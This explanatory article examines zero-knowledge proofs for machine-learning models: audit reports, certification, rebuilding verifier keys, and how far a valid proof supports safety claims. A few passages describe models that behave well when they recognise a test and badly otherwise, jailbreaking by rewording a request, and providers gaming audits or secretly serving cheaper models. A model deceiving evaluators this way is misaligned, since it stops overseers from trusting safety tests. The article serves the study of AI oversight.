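Finding C was that one eye's proof could pass for both. Least Authority marked it "resolved" on the assumption that World's backend, which was outside the audit, checks the signatures on the hashed commitments. If the backend skipped that check, a cheater could send the left eye's proof twice with matching hashes and made-up signatures, and every comparison in the audited code would succeed.

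An audit report can also mark an item "Resolved" without confirming a security property. Least Authority asked for an explanation of World's missing lookup check and marked the request "Resolved" once the developers had written their analysis and cited it in the code. That status doesn't mean the auditors endorsed the analysis.

Developers also describe their own repairs. Google's *Reviews* covers Longfellow, a library that proves facts from digital identity documents and doesn't run machine-learning models. Google reports that it has addressed every issue Trail of Bits raised. One high-severity issue was that the library doesn't check the hash of the circuit it receives. Google considers the check too slow to repeat for each proof and expects the verifier's operator to do it once at startup. An operator who reads only that Google has "addressed" the issue might never add the check.

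The status "acknowledged" is weaker still, because it means that the developers have read a finding, not that they have fixed it. Consensys' *Linea Plonk Verifier* (2023) rates as critical the finding that a single party created the setup parameters and so could have kept the means to forge proofs. It recommends a ceremony with many contributors, like the one EZKL relies on, and lists the finding as "acknowledged".

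An audit report may recommend fixes without confirming that they work. In zkSecurity's *Audit of Renegade's Circuits and Smart Contracts*, the consultants advise the client to make sure it fixes the high-severity findings properly. For Silent Protocol, they confirm that the patches for all high- and medium-severity issues work, but this covers only the problems they had found.

### Reviews and certification

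Consensys wrote its 2023 report about a network that Consensys was developing. No rule prevents a company from auditing its own circuits, because circuit auditing has no certification scheme like those for other cryptographic products.

The best-known of these schemes uses FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and stores keys. The US standards agency NIST runs the scheme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to the agency's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

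In NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module against published requirements. If a requirement is unclear, the laboratory can ask the two agencies for guidance. Two reviewers at the programme then examine the laboratory's submission and send comments until the laboratory has answered them all. The programme adds the module to its public list only after this review.

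NIST also requires the laboratories, which are independent of the vendors, to be accredited by a separate programme called NVLAP. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) includes procedures for maintaining a laboratory's proficiency, renewing its accreditation and dealing with a change of owner.

| | FIPS 140-3 validation | Zero-knowledge circuit audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Government agencies, in published documents | The client and the firm, for each engagement |
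| Who accredits the tester | NVLAP | Nobody |
| Who checks the tester's work | Two reviewers from the programme | The firm itself, and readers if the client publishes the report |
| What the result covers | A tested version in a tested configuration | A commit, within the agreed scope |
| What happens when the code changes | The new version has no validation until the programme approves it | Nothing formal; the old report stays online |

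Under the strict rule about changes, a module loses its validated status when the vendor patches a security flaw, even though the original version with the flaw remains validated. NIST has an expedited route for security fixes, which shortens the time the patched module is unvalidated. NIST also scheduled certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026.

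As of December 2026, there appears to be no public standard for auditing zero-knowledge circuits and no body that accredits the auditors. The closest document is probably ISO/IEC 27565, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which gives guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to reduce how much personal data people have to share and lists functional requirements for various business uses. An organisation could use it when choosing a proof system, but it isn't a test of whether a particular circuit is sound. A customer who hears that a circuit is "certified" should therefore ask who certified it and against what criteria.

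A standard could at least require every report to state the audited commit, the assumptions and the person-weeks spent. Standardising the search for flaws would be harder. A laboratory can test a cipher by encrypting known messages and comparing the results with the correct ones, but a circuit with missing constraints can pass every test of that kind. Least Authority found the gap between World's two proofs by considering them together, which is hard to reduce to a fixed procedure.

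### From the audited code to the running verifier

An audit covers a snapshot of the source code, and several steps lie between that snapshot and the running program a customer relies on. An outsider can check most of these steps if the developers publish the source.

| Link | How an outsider can check it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Audited revision to repaired revision | Compare the two commits named in the report | Other changes made during the repairs |
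| Repaired revision to release | Compare the release's source with the repaired commit | New features, or a package built from different code |
| Release to compiled circuit | Compile the model with the same release and settings | Another compiler version, another scale or secret source code |
| Compiled circuit to verifying key | Rebuild the key and check the records of the setup | Different parameters, or a setup run by one party |
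| Verifying key to deployed verifier | Compare the rebuilt key with the one in use | An old key, a different verifier program or a later replacement |

Code can change substantially between an audit and the check of its repairs. LambdaClass' *ethrex completes its first external security audit* describes an audit of software for running Ethereum networks, not machine-learning models. Five researchers from Least Authority spent three weeks on version 9.0.0 and reported 20 issues. Development continued, so they checked the repairs in version 11.0.0. Checking 20 repairs is much less work than reviewing everything that changed since version 9, so this check doesn't amount to a full audit of version 11.

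zkSecurity audited the circuits of the exchange Lighter in stages, and reviewed those for emergency withdrawals in November 2025. In April 2026 the source code for those circuits still wasn't public, so users couldn't check whether the contract on Ethereum matched it. Lighter then published the code. L2BEAT, a research organisation that tracks Ethereum layer-2 networks, rebuilt the circuits and found that they matched the deployed contract, according to Live Bitcoin News' *L2BEAT Just Removed a Major Trust Risk From This Ethereum L2*.

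Anyone can repeat the comparison, because the contract contains the verifying keys and, as L2BEAT notes, Lighter provides a script that regenerates them. A match shows that the keys in the contract correspond to the published source. Someone still has to compare that source with the commit zkSecurity read to establish that the audit applies to the contract.

Rebuilding a key isn't always easy. For one verifier used by the ZKsync network, L2BEAT specifies a particular version of Ubuntu and an NVIDIA graphics processor, and it rented a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. For Linea, rebuilding was impossible as of March 2025 because the circuit's source code wasn't public, according to L2BEAT's *ZK Catalog*. Outside auditors had nonetheless reviewed parts of the system the year before.

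In Groth16, the verifying key depends on random numbers from a setup specific to each circuit, so recompiling the circuit doesn't reproduce the key. Circuitscan's *Circom Compilation Pipeline* therefore requires Groth16 users to provide the final proving key as well as the circuit's source. Citrea's *Trusted Setup Verification*, which covers a bridge to Bitcoin, has outsiders rebuild the circuit, download the exact setup files, check the record of the setup ceremony, and compare the resulting hashes with the published ones.

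A mismatch may only mean that the customer used a different compiler version, model setting or parameter file, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But until someone explains it, the customer has no reason to believe that the audited compiler produced the circuit used for the proofs.

### EZKL's two audit statements

In April 2026, Zkonduit stated on the front page of its EZKL repository that "v21.0.0 has been audited by Trail of Bits" and linked to the report. In July 2026, the security page of EZKL's documentation still read, "ezkl has not been audited and we make no guarantees on its security."

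Trail of Bits' catalogue dates the review to March 2025, so the documentation page is probably out of date. A customer who read only that page would miss the audit. The line in the repository applies to only one version, but a reader could easily assume it covers others. Zkonduit's installation instructions use the command `pip install ezkl`, which normally fetches the newest release. A provider who wants the audited version has to request it by number, and then goes without any security fixes released since.

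A provider who uses version 21.0.0 may still rely on another program to check the proofs. In November 2025, zkVerify (2025), a blockchain specialising in checking proofs, added its own component for EZKL. Trail of Bits (2025) had spent three weeks reviewing zkVerify in February of that year and reported two minor points, one about the order of events and one about outdated dependencies. This review and the firm's review of EZKL both took place at least eight months before the EZKL component went live, so they do not show that the firm audited both halves of the system, though a customer could easily conclude that they do. The component may reuse audited code, or a later audit may cover it, but the customer would have to find out.

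The repository also provides EZKL "as is", with no warranty. Open-source projects routinely include such a clause, whether or not anyone has audited them.

### Why the reports still count as evidence

The disclaimers matter less because readers can check much of a good report themselves. In finding B of the first World audit, Least Authority gives the file and line where the verifier should have compared the number of commitments with the number of rows. Anyone who has the audited commit can open that line and see whether the check is there. They can also run the attack against the audited and repaired commits. If the audited version accepts the false proof and the repaired version rejects it, they have confirmed the finding without relying on the firm's reputation.

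The same openness lets readers find the auditors' mistakes. Anyone who recalculates Least Authority's example of the faulty secret shares will notice the wrong remainder mentioned earlier, and will see that the finding still holds once the remainder is corrected.

Least Authority names George Gkitsas and Jasper Hepp as the researchers on both World audits, so readers can look up their other work and see that the second audit did not bring in new reviewers.

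Public repairs let later researchers build on earlier reviews. In Longfellow, Trail of Bits found that a circuit took the length of a string from a private value the prover controlled, and Google fixed the flaw. David Cook of ISRG, an internet security non-profit, reported another flaw in the circuit for identity documents. The circuit looked up facts by their position in the document but didn't check that the position fell inside it. A dishonest prover could point past the end, where nothing constrained the data, and insert false facts, such as a date of birth. Google explained the flaw publicly and fixed it in version 0.8.4.

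These strengths apply mainly to what auditors find. A reproducible flaw is strong evidence regardless of who reports it. The weight of a statement that auditors "did not identify" a flaw depends on how thorough the search was, and some risk remains even after a thorough one. The client also pays for the audit and usually decides whether to publish it.

### A checklist for reading a report

1. Read the full report instead of the announcement. Note who wrote it and whether the firm has ties to the developer.
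2. Find the audited commit and the commit with the repairs, then compare both with the version in use.
3. Check whether the scope includes the circuit, the compiler and the verifier.
4. List every assumption and ask who is responsible for making it true. For World's finding C, that means asking whether the backend checks the signatures.
5. For each serious finding, read the explanation under the status. "Resolved" may depend on other code, and "acknowledged" may mean that the flaw is still there.
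6. Look for requests that the auditors left open, such as Least Authority's call for another audit of World's finished verifier.
7. Rebuild the verifying key, or find an independent party that has done so and published the steps.
8. Find out which program checks the proofs, where its key comes from and who can replace either one.
9. Search for flaws that researchers have disclosed since the date of the report, including in the libraries the system uses.

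## From a valid proof to a claim about safety

If the circuit, compiler, proof system and verifier are all sound, a customer who checks a valid proof knows that a model with the committed weights gives a certain output for a certain input. To conclude that the model is safe, the customer also needs evidence about the weights, the input, the outputs that came without proofs and the inputs nobody has tried.

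### What the proof leaves open

A provider can commit to any weights, including harmful ones. If a medical chatbot's weights lead it to recommend a fatal dose, the provider can still prove that the advice came from those weights. A valid proof also doesn't show that a large model did the work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a provider can keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters but choose weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model.

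A proof can be valid even if the input is false. World, for example, relies on its Orb camera to authenticate each image. If the Orb accepted an artificial eye, it would commit to the fake image, and every later proof based on that image would be valid. Many zkML applications have nothing like the Orb. A loan applicant who overstates their salary gets a valid proof that the model approved someone with the overstated salary. To rule this out, the lender would need to check the employer's signature on something like a payslip.

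Providers may also prove only some of their answers. South and colleagues suggested proving an answer only when a customer challenges it. They acknowledge that this slightly weakens the guarantee, because the proof shows that the committed model can produce the answer, not that it did so originally. A provider could serve a cheaper model and still pass a challenge to any answer that the committed model would also have given.

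Suppose the cheaper model disagrees with the committed one on 5% of queries. If the provider uses the cheaper model for every query, each random challenge has a 5% chance of exposing the switch, and 50 challenges have a 92% chance. If the provider uses it for only one query in ten, 50 challenges have a 22% chance. Each challenge also costs far more than an ordinary answer, so South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers who catch a provider, to cover the cost of challenges that find nothing.

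Finally, a proof for one input is weak evidence about others. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request and then comply when the user rewords it. Even a proof that covers a whole test can be misleading. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a provider who knew the audit data in advance could certify a model as more than 99% accurate on those data when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The attack doesn't break the cryptography. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

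### A proved score of 950 out of 1,000

Suppose a provider commits to a model's weights and to a test of 1,000 questions, then proves that the model answered 950 correctly. The proof establishes that count for the quantised model, which may differ slightly from the original. Customers care about the model's accuracy on the questions they will ask, which the proof does not establish.

The cryptography adds almost no uncertainty. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents an auditing system described below, Liang, Guo and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security for their proofs, or roughly a one in 10³⁸ chance that a false result passes.

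The choice of questions adds much more. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of those that users will ask, the standard error is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0069

or 0.69 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or 1.4 points, so the model's accuracy on all such questions is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%.

A regulator may want more than 95% confidence. Luck and colleagues use a stricter formula, in which the chance that the measured and true error rates differ by more than δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²) for n questions. With 10,000 questions, the two rates would differ by more than 2 points in fewer than one audit in 1,000. With 1,000 questions, they could differ by about 6 points at the same confidence, so an auditor who measured 95% accuracy could claim a true accuracy of only about 89% or higher.

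Proving time grows with the number of questions. South and colleagues took 46 minutes to prove each token from a small language model, so proving 1,000 one-token answers would occupy one machine for 32 days, and 10,000 would take most of a year.

None of these calculations accounts for test questions leaking into the training data. If the model had memorised the answers to 600 leaked questions, it would have answered only 350 of the other 400 correctly, or 87.5%, which is well below the interval.

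A badly chosen test can mislead too. If the questions are all in English, the score is poor evidence of how the model treats users who write in Malay. An average can also hide poor results for one group. If 900 of the questions concern adults and 100 concern children, a model could get 880 of the first group right and only 70 of the second, for the same total of 950. South and colleagues note that outsiders can look for such differences if the provider publishes the proof of every answer, but not if it publishes a single combined proof of the score. However, a competitor could use the published answers to train a copy of the model.

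A provider can also choose which score to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading AI lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best one. If 27 versions were all 95% accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score about 96.4% on a 1,000-question test by chance. The provider could give a valid proof of that score without mentioning the other 26.

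Luck and colleagues fix the order of events to prevent a provider from fitting its model to the test. The provider commits to the model, the auditor draws fresh questions, and the provider then proves the score. The provider has then seen those questions, so the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. The procedure doesn't help if the auditor draws questions from the wrong population, such as only English speakers.

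### Proposals for oversight

In 2024, South and colleagues proposed combining proofs of individual outputs into a certificate of a model's test score. Proving time depended more on the number of operations than on the number of weights. The image decoder they tested had four times as many weights as the language model but took about a twentieth of the time to prove.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) also covers training. Its system, ZkAudit, first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. A user can then propose a calculation on the data or weights, and the provider publishes the result with a proof.

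A user who suspects a platform of hiding certain items could check where its model ranks them. In a test on film recommendations, estimating an item's rank to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and to within 1 point cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 flower photographs for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. Auditing how the recommendations would change if the model were trained differently cost $8,456, because it involved training the model twice.

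These proofs are only as informative as the calculation they verify. The copyright audit shows that no photograph resembles the protected work by an agreed measure, but that measure might miss an altered copy. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also warn that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

Proving every step of training would take far too long for a large language model, so Liang and colleagues prove only how the finished model performs. The auditor chooses what to measure, then the trainer commits to the model, and the auditor picks the test text only after that. The auditor could measure the model's prediction error, the gap between two groups of people, or a score on prompts that the model should refuse. The researchers estimated proving times by adding up measurements of the main operations on artificial data, rather than timing a complete proof. They caution that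 a certificate is evidence about one property on the chosen text and doesn't guarantee safety more broadly.

Other researchers reduce proving time by proving only some parts of the model. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider commits to the values at every boundary between parts, then proves the first and last parts and a random selection of the rest. For TinyLlama, which has 47 parts, proving seven took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all of them. But if the provider cheated in one of the middle parts, the five chosen at random would have only an 11% chance of including it. If the provider cheated this way on 20 audited answers, the chance of catching at least one would be about 90%.

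*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only the values along a path through the network. Committing to all the values from a run took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The drawbacks are that the guarantee is statistical, the proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and customers see some of the model's weights.

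The fastest full proofs come from the company Attestable. According to Xia and colleagues' review, it proves 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one graphics processor. At that rate, a 16,000-token text takes about five minutes. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary on the launch, notes that Attestable describes the benchmark as alpha, supports texts of up to 16,000 tokens and converts the model's matrix multiplications to whole numbers.

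Attestable's result weakens the objection in *Beyond Training* to zkML's computational overhead, at least for mid-sized models. But Trask and colleagues describe frontier models as growing beyond trillions of parameters.

The costs below come from different machines and tasks, so they show how far each approach has reached, not which one is most efficient.

| Proposal | What the proof establishes | Model | Reported cost |
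|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The committed model gave these test answers | Image decoder, 1.1 million parameters; language model, 250,000 | 142 seconds per image; 2,781 seconds per token |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The committed data produced the weights, and an agreed calculation gives this result | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million parameters, and a small recommender | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |
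| DeepProve, in Xia and colleagues' review | The committed model generated the whole text | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion, in the test above | 277 seconds for 7 of 47 parts |
| Liang and colleagues | The committed model gets this score on text the auditor chose later | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens, for the measured operations |
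| Attestable | The committed model produced the output | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |

### Agreements between states

Governments may one day want similar evidence from one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after testing how much the models would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. To verify that a state is complying, other states would need to know that the declared model is the one in use, that it passed the test, and that the state isn't also running an undeclared model.

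A zkML proof could help with the first two questions, but it can't reveal a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, so the proposal has no model size or cost to compare with the systems in the table.

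*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It aims to check that declared work matches what the chips in a known data centre did and that the declaration covers all of their use. It leaves open whether the declared work complies with the rules, so a state could pass this check by accurately declaring that it had trained a forbidden model.

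The rule itself may also fail to prevent the harm that worried the states, even if every state proves that it complied. Baker and colleagues give the example of a limit on the number of operations used in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that models well below such limits can still pose significant risks. It also finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those available now are of limited use for treaties.

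States don't need to wait for the cryptography to mature before verifying agreements about AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could also look for undeclared equipment, which a proof about a declared model can't reveal.

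### Vendors' safety claims

Lagrange's documentation for DeepProve presents proofs as a response to the dangers of superintelligence and lists military applications among the critical systems that need them. In an article on how the system works, Lagrange (2025) also imagines banks proving that their credit decisions are fair. But the article describes the proof itself more modestly, as showing that "the output Y came from running the model on input X".

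| Lagrange's language | What a valid proof would establish | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Prevent harmful or deceptive AI behavior" | The committed model produced the harmful answer | Tests that find such answers, and a way to stop them |
| "Understand and verify AI logic" | The calculation used the hidden weights correctly | An explanation of why those weights gave that answer |
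| Fair credit decisions | The committed model assessed this applicant | Evidence that the model treats different groups fairly |
| Military applications | The committed model labelled this image as a tank | Evidence that the image is genuine and the label is right |

In its documentation, Lagrange warns of deceptive AI systems that use one strategy to pass safety tests and another once people rely on them. Commitments would expose a provider that switched models after the test. But a single model can behave well when it recognises a test and badly otherwise, and every proof will still be valid because the model's weights never change.

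EZKL's documentation describes zkML as one component of a larger system that developers have to design carefully, and warns that attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data, remain possible.

### Why identity and integrity still matter

Many safety arguments depend on what proofs establish, although proofs can't replace safety tests. Suppose a laboratory tests a model in March and finds that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. That result is relevant to an answer a customer receives in June only if the same model produced the answer and nobody altered the calculation.

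Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, whatever rules an international agreement sets, much of the work is identifying which models, data and code a state used, so that others can test them.

Proofs can also help investigators after something goes wrong. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with a valid proof, investigators know that the approved model can produce it, so they can examine the model and the tests it passed. The provider can't claim the transcript was forged. If the provider can't prove the answer, investigators have reason to suspect a different model or an edited response, although a technical fault could also be responsible.

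This argument shows that customers need to know which model they are using, but they can check this without zkML when the weights are public. The proof has to cover everything the safety argument relies on. Many chatbots, for example, use a separate filter to block dangerous answers. If the laboratory tested the model and filter together, a proof for the model alone doesn't show that the filter was running in June.

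### Secure hardware and re-execution

Secure hardware can support the same claim much faster. A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor that encrypts the data in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. As the software loads, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Outsiders can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expect.

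Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts. Google sent the model's weights to the enclave, and AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, sent the prompts, which had never been given to a model. This setup was meant to keep each organization from seeing the other's material. The researchers reported a computing overhead of less than 5%, whereas most of the proof systems above are far slower than the models they check.

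An enclave requires its users to trust more things. It protects them if the chip manufacturer keeps its keys secret and doesn't collude with the cloud provider. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the chip's report. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all of Google's code or rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that its hash matched. AVERI accepted these conditions, but a rival government might not. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for verification that relies on features built into chips.

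*Attestable Audits* (2025) also proposes running safety benchmarks in secure hardware and acknowledges the same dependence on the hardware provider. Even if an enclave runs a test correctly, the test may have leaked or been badly chosen.

Re-execution is the simplest option in principle. Someone else runs the model on the same input and compares the answers. If the weights are private, the provider has to share them with whoever reruns the model. Different processors can also round numbers differently, so the method needs software that makes every machine produce the same result. Xia and colleagues describe a version in which several providers run the model and a referee resolves any disagreement. It works if at least one provider is honest, but a customer can't verify the result alone, which a proof would allow.

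The methods can be combined. In one system that Xia and colleagues describe, the provider commits to intermediate values while fine-tuning a model, and secure hardware later repeats randomly chosen parts of the calculation. This increased training time by 11% to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also required storing 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the evidence must remain checkable later and nobody trusts the hardware. It favors proving a sample when queries arrive constantly, and secure hardware when everyone trusts the chip manufacturer. A bank defending one disputed loan decision might therefore pay for a full proof, while a chatbot company answering millions of questions a day would probably choose one of the cheaper methods.
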